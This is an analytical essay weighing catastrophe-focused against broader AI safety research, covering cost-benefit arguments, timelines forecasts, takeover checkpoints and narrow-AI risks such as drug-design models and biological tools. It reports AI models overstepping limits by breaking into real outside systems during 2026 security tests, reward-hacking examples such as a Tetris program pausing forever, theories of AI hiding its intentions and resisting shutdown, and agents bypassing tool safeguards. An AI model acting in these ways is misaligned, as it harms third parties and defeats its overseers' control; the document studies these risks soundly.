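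The two calculations give very different amounts. One per cent of American GDP is around $280 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. Both can be right that spending should rise, but neither offers evidence that AI safety research could use hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safer.

Leaving future people out can even weaken the case for caution. Jones cites his earlier result that quite large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI would also lower death rates. A generation that cares only about itself has a lot to gain from technology that might cure its diseases.

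### Counting future generations

If the people who would never be born also count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, are among those who make this argument. Shulman and Thornley break it into three claims: the future population could be enormous, its members' lives would probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal.

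Suppose, again only for illustration, that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. Spending $100 million to cut the risk by one in a million would then save a million future lives in expectation, as well as 8,000 present ones. That is about a hundred times as many as the programme on present harms would save, so it would still save more if it were nearly a hundred times less effective. The comparison with Pascal's wager is then hard to dismiss, because a guess about a tiny change in probability outweighs any benefit that anyone could observe.

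Jones tries a far more modest version. He counts a future population the same size as the present one and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. The best level of spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

Many people reject the idea that it is a loss if someone never exists. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument leads to policies too extreme for a democratic government to adopt. If extinction is that bad, a state should impose very heavy burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists not to work on anything slightly dangerous, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would vote such a government out. Shulman and Thornley conclude that people who care about the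 far future should campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the reasoning from the inside, by accepting that future people count. His point is that humanity has to survive every later century too. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

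*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a 10% risk per century, this comes to nine centuries' worth of value. Eliminating this century's risk while later risks stay the same raises it to ten. More generally, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, which can never exceed the value of a single century. The result doesn't depend on *r*, so a very high risk doesn't make prevention astronomically valuable. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this century.

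The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. If the risk later settled at one in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries after surviving this one, and removing a ten-percentage-point risk now would add about 1,000 centuries in expectation. AI could help bring about this lower risk, because safe and powerful AI could help to prevent other catastrophes, as Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. But risk would have to fall to a very low level and stay there for thousands of years, and no one has much evidence about whether it would. The case based on people alive today promises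 a smaller benefit but doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. By contrast, discrimination by hiring software may be serious and have gone on for years, but it could still be ended after another year's delay.

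Many present harms are irreversible for the people who suffer them, as a critic could point out. Compensation doesn't bring back a driver killed in a crash, and a patient who gets treatment too late may never recover. This is a good reason not to describe present harms as minor or temporary. But other people survive to investigate the crash, and what they learn can protect future drivers.

The more awkward problem is that very few catastrophes are irreversible. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000. On his figures, humanity would eventually recover from nearly all nuclear wars, including ones that killed billions. The same must be true of most AI catastrophes that people discuss, such as an engineered pandemic that killed 20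 million people. So irreversibility is a reason to prioritise *existential* risk, but not everything that a policy document calls catastrophic. Anyone who wants the field to focus on large but recoverable disasters has to argue from the number of deaths, which again means comparing lives saved per dollar.

Irreversibility is also at least as strong a reason for delay as for research. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's finding that it can be best to adopt a new technology later when its harms are irreversible. A slower rollout leaves time to study failures in weaker systems, though this helps only if those failures resemble the irreversible one.

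### Who has a reason to prevent it

Some AI harms embarrass the companies that cause them. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which the chief executive called unacceptable. Customers could see the pictures, journalists wrote about them, and Google's reputation suffered. That year, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

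Companies and politicians have much weaker incentives to prevent extinction than to prevent smaller harms. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, who describes extinction risks as market failures because an individual who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible benefit in return. He adds that politicians may not plan beyond the current administration and that people struggle with very small probabilities and very large numbers. Companies would also face no lawsuits after an extinction. Their directors have some reason to be careful, since they would die too, but they would bear only a minute part of the total loss while collecting a large part of the profit from going ahead. Jones calls the effects that AI companies have on other people "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

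Shulman and Thornley describe a further problem, the winner's curse. If ten companies could deploy a dangerous system and each estimates the danger separately, the company that most underestimates it is the most likely to go ahead. The system can therefore be deployed even if their average estimate is sensible. Competition makes this worse, since a company that waits may lose the market to one that doesn't.

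The objection to this argument is that markets and courts neglect many present harms too. An applicant rejected by a hiring model may never find out why. Kroll and colleagues described a medical model that underestimated how ill Black patients were, and those patients didn't know about the model. People harmed in these ways are often poor, scattered and unaware of what happened to them. The argument therefore supports extra attention to harms that ordinary institutions handle badly, which would include extinction and many others.

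Extinction risk from AI is also less neglected than it was. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. Three years later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about it. How much more money the risk deserves depends on how much others already spend on it, so a priority that made sense in 2020 may need a new argument. An inclusive funder would routinely revise that priority, which would be harder for a field that had written it into its definition.

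### Methods that may stop working

A field centred on catastrophe is needed mainly if research on present systems does not automatically protect people from future ones. Critch and Krueger give the clearest account of why it might not. They distinguish safety, which covers physical risks such as those from autonomous vehicles, from existential safety, which concerns humanity's survival. They make three claims about how the two are related.

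Critch and Krueger thought that the AI systems in use in 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Solving those systems' safety problems could still help later if the solutions also worked on more powerful systems. A technique that worked only on weak systems could make matters worse by giving people a false sense of security about strong ones. Problems that many people didn't consider safety problems, such as fairness and accountability, could also threaten humanity's survival once AI had enough influence over the world. Critch and Krueger compared this with human institutions, which can endanger the public if nobody governs them fairly.

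Shulman and Thornley explain how developers' usual ways of correcting AI systems might stop working. Developers train a system by rewarding some outputs, and the system may learn something other than what they intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the model ran to the right anyway. In another case, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Developers have dealt with such problems by switching the system off or changing the reward, which works because the system doesn't understand what they are doing. A more capable system might work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal, and behave well until it was strong enough to resist.

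Häggström sets out the theory behind this worry, which has two parts. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a clever machine need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and hiding their intentions from people who would object. If the second thesis is right, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a strong system than about a weak one. Häggström admits that the theory has not been formally proved, but thinks it has survived a decade of criticism.

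The obvious objection is that researchers can't test anything on systems that don't exist. They may spend years preparing for a superintelligence that turns out to be nothing like the one they imagined, whereas work on existing systems at least produces results that someone can check. The possibility that every current method will fail doesn't help them decide which method to develop next.

Critch and Krueger treat the question of which techniques will carry over as a research problem, and go through 29 areas of existing AI research asking how each might help and what harm it might do. They say they aren't arguing that existential safety is an overriding ethical priority. They focus on extinction because it is more concrete than "catastrophe" and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, and they regard the overlap with smaller problems as an advantage. A researcher could follow their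 whole programme in a field that also covers harms from narrow systems. The possibility that some techniques won't carry over means that somebody has to ask whether methods will scale, but it doesn't show that the field should be about little else.

Critch and Krueger think AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. Someone who centres the field on existential risk therefore still has to consider some systems that fall short of AGI.

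### How much time there is

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecast of when AI could replace human AI researchers. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect that an AI able to replace the best of these researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

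Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that the use of AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their simple extrapolations then give arrival dates for the AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their fuller model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure.

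The group's forecasts have shifted both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive of them gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

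People who were so surprised within three months shouldn't be very confident about next year, and the November update rests heavily on one estimate about one company. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and say that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that these affect the main conclusion. But what surprised them was that AI was moving *faster* than they had expected. Earlier, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress on measurable targets running at only about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, later revised to about 75%.

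Sceptics have lost one of their better arguments. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objected in November 2025 that nobody had observed any link in the chain from self-improving AI to extinction. He wrote that humans had made every major architectural breakthrough since 2023 and that AI progress depended on people buying more computing power. A year later, AI seems to be responsible for much of the acceleration at a leading company. That is a form of the feedback he said was missing, although a speed-up of 1.7 times is still a long way from an intelligence explosion. The forecasts don't address his doubts about the last link, in which an AI's goals turn out to be lethal and impossible to correct, because they estimate when research will be automated, not how likely extinction is.

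Short timelines also support the catastrophe-centred view less than they seem to, because they make preparation urgent but leave less time for it to work. In Jones's model, the best rate of spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger arrives in five years and 10.2% if it arrives in twenty, yet the remaining risk is still higher in the five-year case (0.78% against 0.62%). If the AI Futures Project is right, a ten-year research programme may finish too late, and the money might do more good in work on pausing or slowing AI development, which Lifland and colleagues recommend.

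### Would fixing human failings be enough?

Some critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but deny that preventing one requires studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument from remarks in the press. The critics argue that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human weaknesses, such as carelessness, greed, poor foresight and a readiness to believe hype. Reducing those weaknesses would therefore reduce the risk, and society already has good reasons to reduce them because they also cause ordinary accidents. The critics conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

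Swoboda and colleagues reply that the conclusion doesn't follow even if every earlier step is right. A society can work on both, and may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which human weaknesses would be most dangerous. They also question whether human failings are always necessary. Several groups of researchers might each act reasonably and still produce a dangerous combination. A defender could call the failure to notice the combination a human failing, but if every mistake counts as one, the argument reduces to the truism that people can prevent disasters by not making mistakes.

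Their other reply is that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, pioneers of modern AI, disagree so much about the danger that at least one must be fundamentally wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, a plan that relies on good human judgement is fragile.

Better operator training, independent inspections and honest reporting of failures would help with crashes, biased software and dangerous AI, and nobody needs a theory of superintelligence to introduce them. The argument supports the inclusive view quite well as a reason to start with measures that work against many harms, but it doesn't show that those measures are sufficient.

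### Will there be time to stop?

Other critics expect humanity to have many chances to turn back. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what such a machine was doing and switch it off. By 2023, however, he was warning that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

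Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, with machines running everything from the mines to the chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and people could stop at each stage. They could also refuse to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

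Swoboda and colleagues divide these checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after, and they think the later ones are nearly useless. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money, manipulate its operators, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Switching it off might also shut down the power grids and banks that had come to depend on it.

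This reply is a little too easy, because its conclusion that nobody could stop the AI rests on granting the AI whatever abilities it needs. The physical dependence that Richards and colleagues describe is real, and an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power stations would not last long. Häggström answers that an AI without robots could deceive people into doing the work. Richards and colleagues had anticipated this, and recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation by existing systems. That is worth doing, but their own argument starts from an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, and such training seems a weak defence against one.

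The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, and then agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. New models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for looking inside them can produce convincing but false explanations. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 letter, and companies that would not stop when profits were modest are unlikely to stop when profits are vast. A treaty or a law might work better than a letter, but someone would have to prepare it in advance, which is the kind of work that the checkpoints argument was meant to make unnecessary. Checkpoints also don't help much with a catastrophe that builds up gradually and has no obvious moment for stopping.

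### Models that left their tests

Incidents involving several AI models in 2026 were a small test of these ideas. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems four times during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. As is standard for such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

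The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. A rate of four in 481 million would understate how often models misbehave when they can, because a great many of the transcripts came from models that had no way of reaching the internet. Nine in 43 is closer to that rate, but only for one model, with its safeguards removed, on one difficult task.

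The incidents show that current models can be reckless and can break into real systems without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Critics who emphasise human failings are partly right, because a correct configuration would have prevented the four intrusions. But it would not have prevented the British case, in which the testers deliberately connected the model.

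The most troubling detail for the checkpoints argument is that one of the four intrusions took place in January 2026 and Anthropic did not discover it until August. Richards and colleagues imagined people reaching each checkpoint and choosing whether to go on, but nobody had decided to let a model into an outside system.

The evidence about extinction is much thinner. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and the models were pursuing tasks that people had set them, however badly. An AI takeover of the kind Häggström describes would require a model with lasting aims of its own that conflicted with human survival, the ability to keep people from stopping it, and some means of killing or permanently disempowering billions of them. None of the incidents involved anything like this. They do make it easier to believe that a model could fail to learn what its developers wanted,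 since one that will harm strangers to finish an exercise has not reliably learned it. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably raise it a little, but could not work out from the incidents how much to raise it.

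## Whether a narrow system can cause a sudden catastrophe

An AI that took over the world would have to plan, persuade and outmanoeuvre people in many areas of life. Other disasters might require far fewer abilities. A model trained only on protein data, for example, could be useful to someone who wants to start a pandemic. If so, even people who define AI safety as preventing catastrophe have a reason to study narrow systems.

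The argument that a catastrophe does not require general intelligence has three premises. First, some domains involve things that can kill people on a very large scale, such as pathogens, toxic chemicals and weapons. Second, a system can become skilled in one of these domains by learning from that domain's data alone. Third, people will build such systems, and some will misuse them or trust them too much.

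The news site Transformer makes the same point in *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*: "A toddler with a gun can still be deadly." The article concedes that losing control of AI depends on AGI, but predicts that other dangers will arrive sooner. Because AI progress has been uneven, the first society-wide harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

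But the article switches between "short of AGI" and "narrow", which mean different things. One of its examples is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model whose extreme flattery of users may have contributed to several suicides. It is much easier to show that AI could cause a catastrophe before it matches humans at everything than to show that a system built for one task could.

The argument also leaves out that somebody had to make the toddler's gun, load it and leave it within reach. Similarly, a system with one dangerous skill supplies only part of what a disaster needs, and people or other machines have to supply the rest. Most of the serious disagreement is about how hard the rest is to supply.

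### What one domain's data can teach

Training a system on a single task works best when examples are plentiful, feedback comes quickly, the task is isolated from the rest of the world and old examples stay valid. Chess meets all these conditions. A program can play itself millions of times, each game produces a result within minutes, nothing outside the board matters, and the rules stay the same.

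Emotional manipulation may meet these conditions worryingly well. Huge numbers of people can react to a message, influencing one person depends little on what happens elsewhere, and human psychology changes slowly. A system might become very good at manipulating people's feelings without being able to win an argument with them.

Extortion is a poor fit for a narrow system. A system learning it by trial and error might wait months to find out whether a threat had led to an arrest, and by then the police might have changed their methods. To keep succeeding against people who were trying to stop it, the system would have to reason about detectives, banks, courts and rivals, so it would no longer be narrow.

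Biology meets the conditions in some areas but not in others. Protein sequences are abundant because evolution has produced billions of working examples. In May 2026 Biohub, a non-profit research organisation started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released open models that learn from these sequences. Biohub (2026) describes models that predict protein structures and design new proteins that work in laboratory experiments, none of which required a system that could hold a conversation. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), the models have mapped 6.8 billion sequences, and laboratory tests confirmed that their designs bound strongly to five proteins involved in cancer and immunity.

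Data on what a substance does inside a living body are much scarcer. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of AI in drug design, reports that models that predict the properties of possible drugs often do badly on unfamiliar molecules because their training data are sparse or biased. Someone looking for harmful effects would have the same problem. Nobody has a large, reliable dataset on how engineered pathogens spread among people, and an attacker could not collect one quickly or in secret.

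In January 2025 another review, *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design*, still doubted that generative models were genuinely useful for designing new drug molecules. Biohub's results don't directly refute that, because most drugs of the kind it discussed are small chemicals, not proteins, but they make it risky to rely on the doubt for long. So the premise about learning from data is sound for some dangerous skills, particularly design, and weak for others, particularly predicting how an attack would go in the real world.

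### Catastrophes at each level of AI

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions are to blame. They count only disasters that would end civilisation or cause human extinction, so mass deaths alone would not qualify.

| Level | What the AI is like | Examples of catastrophe |
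|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | May be superhuman in one domain, but cannot improve itself | An accident in critical infrastructure; terrorists using AI in biotechnology; swarms of armed drones |
| Young AI | More capable than most people and able to improve itself, but not yet superintelligent | The AI kills people to gain power, or stages a disaster in order to escape its developers |
| Mature AI | Has taken over the world | The AI pursues a goal that leaves no room for people, or two such AIs enter a cold war |

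With narrow systems, nearly all the blame falls on people who make mistakes, take reckless risks or want to do harm. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help against these dangers. If a field organised around catastrophe focuses mainly on superintelligence, it would therefore be unprepared for some of the events it exists to prevent.

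They look most closely at a computer virus with some AI in it. Such a virus might trick people into installing it, adapt to many kinds of hardware, and take over cars, drones or factories. They conclude that a virus affecting only one of these would not cause extinction. A global catastrophe would require many viruses at once, or one that could reach almost every computerised system and was designed to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines.

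The classification is useful as a list of possibilities, but Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating the probabilities to future work. Their virus is also not very narrow, since it writes convincing emails, models its surroundings and adapts to them, as general-purpose language models now do. Some other entries at the narrow level, such as mass unemployment, would unfold over years or decades and raise different questions from a sudden disaster.

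### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The best-documented case of a narrow system put to a harmful purpose is the chemical-weapons experiment that Hendrycks and colleagues recount. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that in 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina firm that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, wondered what would happen if they used their own software to do harm.

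The software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and gives each one a score. Urbina and Ekins reversed its usual penalty for toxicity and left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac with openly available data. The run produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than VX. Urbina said the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

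They did not narrow down the list, or make or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the 40,000 are as toxic as the model predicted, how many a chemist could make, or how many would stay stable long enough to use. The experiment also did not address how a weapon would be delivered to its victims.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, argues that the danger lies in how easily the team redirected the search and how much it found, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. This is only partly right, because the ease of reversing the model's predictions wouldn't matter if they were worthless. The best evidence that they were not worthless is that the program arrived at real chemical weapons without the team having entered the exact structure of the one they started from.

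But the presence of known weapons on the list is also reassuring, because an attacker doesn't need AI to learn that VX exists. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University suggested that producing so many candidates so fast could still speed up weapons development.

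Urbina and his colleagues proposed that developers check users' credentials before giving them access to models or data that are easy to misuse. Developers could also offer a model only through an online interface that limits the kinds and number of molecules a user can request. These measures are cheap and sensible, but they are easy to get around if an equivalent model is available elsewhere, and a program that can run overnight on an old computer is hard to stop from spreading.

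### Biological design tools and their safeguards

Pathogens are a greater worry than chemicals because they can spread by themselves. The research organisation RAND, in a project with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, assessed 57 of the most advanced AI tools for biology. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received a "Red" rating for high concern, some because they could help predict which mutations would let a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Another 15 received an "Amber" rating, which calls for case-by-case review.

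In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These look like the same 13 tools, since 13 is 23% of 57. If so, only eight of them were fully open source, but anyone can download those eight, and their makers can't recall the copies.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. That figure overstates the problem, because many of the tools presumably do nothing an attacker would want and so don't need safeguards. It also doesn't show how many of the highly rated tools have safeguards, which is the number that matters.

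A tool's danger also depends on what else its user has access to. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates types of tool by how capable and accessible they are and how bad the consequences of misuse could be. It rates protein design tools "moderate", but treats them as a leading concern when the user can also get the designs made. Tools that only analyse data rate "low". Harvard's Belfer Center also attributes the risk to a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Both assessments fit Dobbe's argument that no model is safe or unsafe on its own.

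In August 2026 RAND published a set of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. They include limiting access to materials and dangerous information, detecting misuse early, and deterring attackers, partly by preparing to contain an outbreak. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the lead author, Steph Guerra, who worries more about openly available tools, many of them from universities, than about drug companies' private ones. She wants tiered access, so that the data most open to misuse go mainly to legitimate scientists.

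Restricting data makes sense if narrow systems learn their skills from it, because developers can't train a model on measurements they can't get. But the same measurements help people develop vaccines and medicines, and Axios notes that the restrictions could slow science down. The restrictions would also do little about models already trained on open data.

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that practical steps for reducing the risk are underdeveloped, despite a good deal of work on evaluating models. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools as they appear, partly because a rating from one year is a poor guide to the next year's tools.

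### What an attacker would still need

An attacker who has a pathogen design on a computer still has to obtain materials, make the pathogen, keep it viable and spread it. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that terrorists, apocalyptic groups and individuals have tried biological attacks with limited success, because such weapons are complicated to build and use. It considers states unlikely to launch large-scale attacks in the near term, because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

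*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites as a precedent the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. If someone with those advantages killed five people, it is not obvious that a better design tool would enable an amateur to kill many.

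How much a tool adds to the risk depends on whether it helps with the step that attackers find hardest. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds if the attacker finds a design, produces the agent and delivers it. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of completing each step.

| | Design | Production | Delivery | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90% | 5% | 20% | 0.9% |
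| A design tool makes design certain | 100% | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| An AI assistant helps with production | 90% | 20% | 20% | 3.6% |

If attackers can already find a usable design, even a perfect design tool barely improves their odds of success. Help with laboratory work improves those odds a great deal, and it is more likely to come from a general-purpose model that can explain procedures and diagnose failures. The Belfer Center considers these lower barriers the most immediate danger and attributes them to language models and open-source biological tools together.

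However, the calculation leaves out severity. A tool might help an expert design a pathogen far more dangerous than any that exists without raising the chance that an attack succeeds. If that chance stayed the same but a successful attack killed ten times as many people, expected deaths would also rise tenfold. Narrow design tools are therefore most worrying in the hands of a skilled group or a state that can already do the laboratory work.

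There is little sign of this yet. In September 2025 Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting new ways to develop biological weapons, and saw their role as helping with steps that people already understood. Guerra said in August 2026 that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), a Commission on Biodefense update, is more alarming. It states that AI working on vast biological datasets is shortening work that used to take years of expertise and costly laboratories. Both can be true, because a process can become much faster and still be too hard for most attackers.

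A tool that makes a pandemic more likely matters to anyone who wants to prevent one, even if the tool couldn't start a pandemic alone and the human attacker who uses it is to blame. A better objection than the attacker's responsibility is that the most effective remedies may have little to do with AI. If companies that make DNA to order checked every order for dangerous sequences, the checks would obstruct attackers whether or not they had used AI. The narrow-systems argument can therefore be correct about the danger even if much of the work of prevention falls to biosecurity.

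### General-purpose models as operators

All this assumes that narrow tools and general-purpose models are separate, but people increasingly use them together. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) described giving two versions of its general-purpose model, Claude, the task of designing small proteins that would attach tightly to 15 target proteins. This is an early step in making some medicines, and it usually takes specialists weeks or months.

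Anthropic supplied detailed instructions, research papers and a great deal of computing power, but gave no further scientific help once the work started. Claude chose where on each target to attach a protein, ran publicly available specialist design programs, compared their results and selected the designs. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of them. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one success. The success rate was 22–35%, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

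Most of the experiment's targets were standard benchmarks that scientists had studied extensively, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to work. Laboratory testing still takes weeks. A protein that sticks to its target is also a long way from being a drug, and further still from being a weapon. But the experiment showed that a general-purpose model can replace much of the expertise needed to operate narrow tools. Anthropic withheld protein design from general users of another of its models, Claude Fable 5, because it thought the skill could be misused.

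A general-purpose model can sometimes do part of the work without the specialist tool. *A case study of the application of AI* found that ChatGPT, which nobody had trained for drug design, could propose chemically sensible drug candidates. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's because its results came from computer predictions, not a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, starts from the observation that ordinary language models already perform strongly on biology research when they have suitable software.

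The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may be able to reproduce some of what a restricted tool does by using published papers and open-source software. Agents might also help someone without training assemble a new narrow tool for a particular purpose. The Forum says safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends checks at several points, including the agent, the tool and the company that makes the DNA.

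The evidence from biology therefore better supports the claim that a catastrophe would not require AGI than the claim that a narrow system could cause one. Claude and the programs it ran fell well short of AGI, but a catastrophe that came from such a combination would be a poor example of one caused by a *narrow* system, since a general-purpose model would have planned and managed the work. Even some of the specialist tools are hard to classify. MegaSyn was clearly narrow, but Biohub's models predict structures, design proteins and map their functions, and Bengio and colleagues would probably call them general-purpose for the reason they give for AlphaFold 3.

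Ignoring the specialist tools would also be a mistake. Claude used them for much of the design, and had access to them because their makers had published them. Researchers who tested only the language model would underestimate what it could do with the right software, and that software could fall outside a law that covered only general-purpose models.

### Accidents between automated systems

Catastrophes can happen without an attacker. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main American stock indices fell abruptly, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and recovered within half an hour. Chin cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that a single large order to sell stock-index contracts, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs, set off the collapse.

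Each of these programs was narrow, and each was doing roughly what its owner wanted. Falling prices can lead such programs to sell, which lowers prices further and leads other programs to sell. This can happen faster than anyone can work out what is going on. Testing each program separately wouldn't have revealed the problem, which Chin calls "algorithmic collision". It also seems to fit the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which Chin cites in a general discussion of risk. The theory holds that in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw.

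The flash crash is weak evidence of catastrophe. Chin describes the consequences of colliding algorithms as "catastrophic", but also defines a catastrophic risk as one of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and the crash came nowhere near that. It killed nobody, and most of the lost value returned within the half-hour. The crash matters because it shows that fast automated systems can produce a large, sudden failure that nobody intended. A similar failure would be far worse in a system where people could not restore the earlier state, such as a power grid that hospitals depend on.

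Nuclear weapons are the most alarming case. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that computer errors have been among the main causes of past nuclear near misses. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The warning system could bring the world close to war without being intelligent, because it was connected to weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people and to leaders who would have had only minutes to decide.

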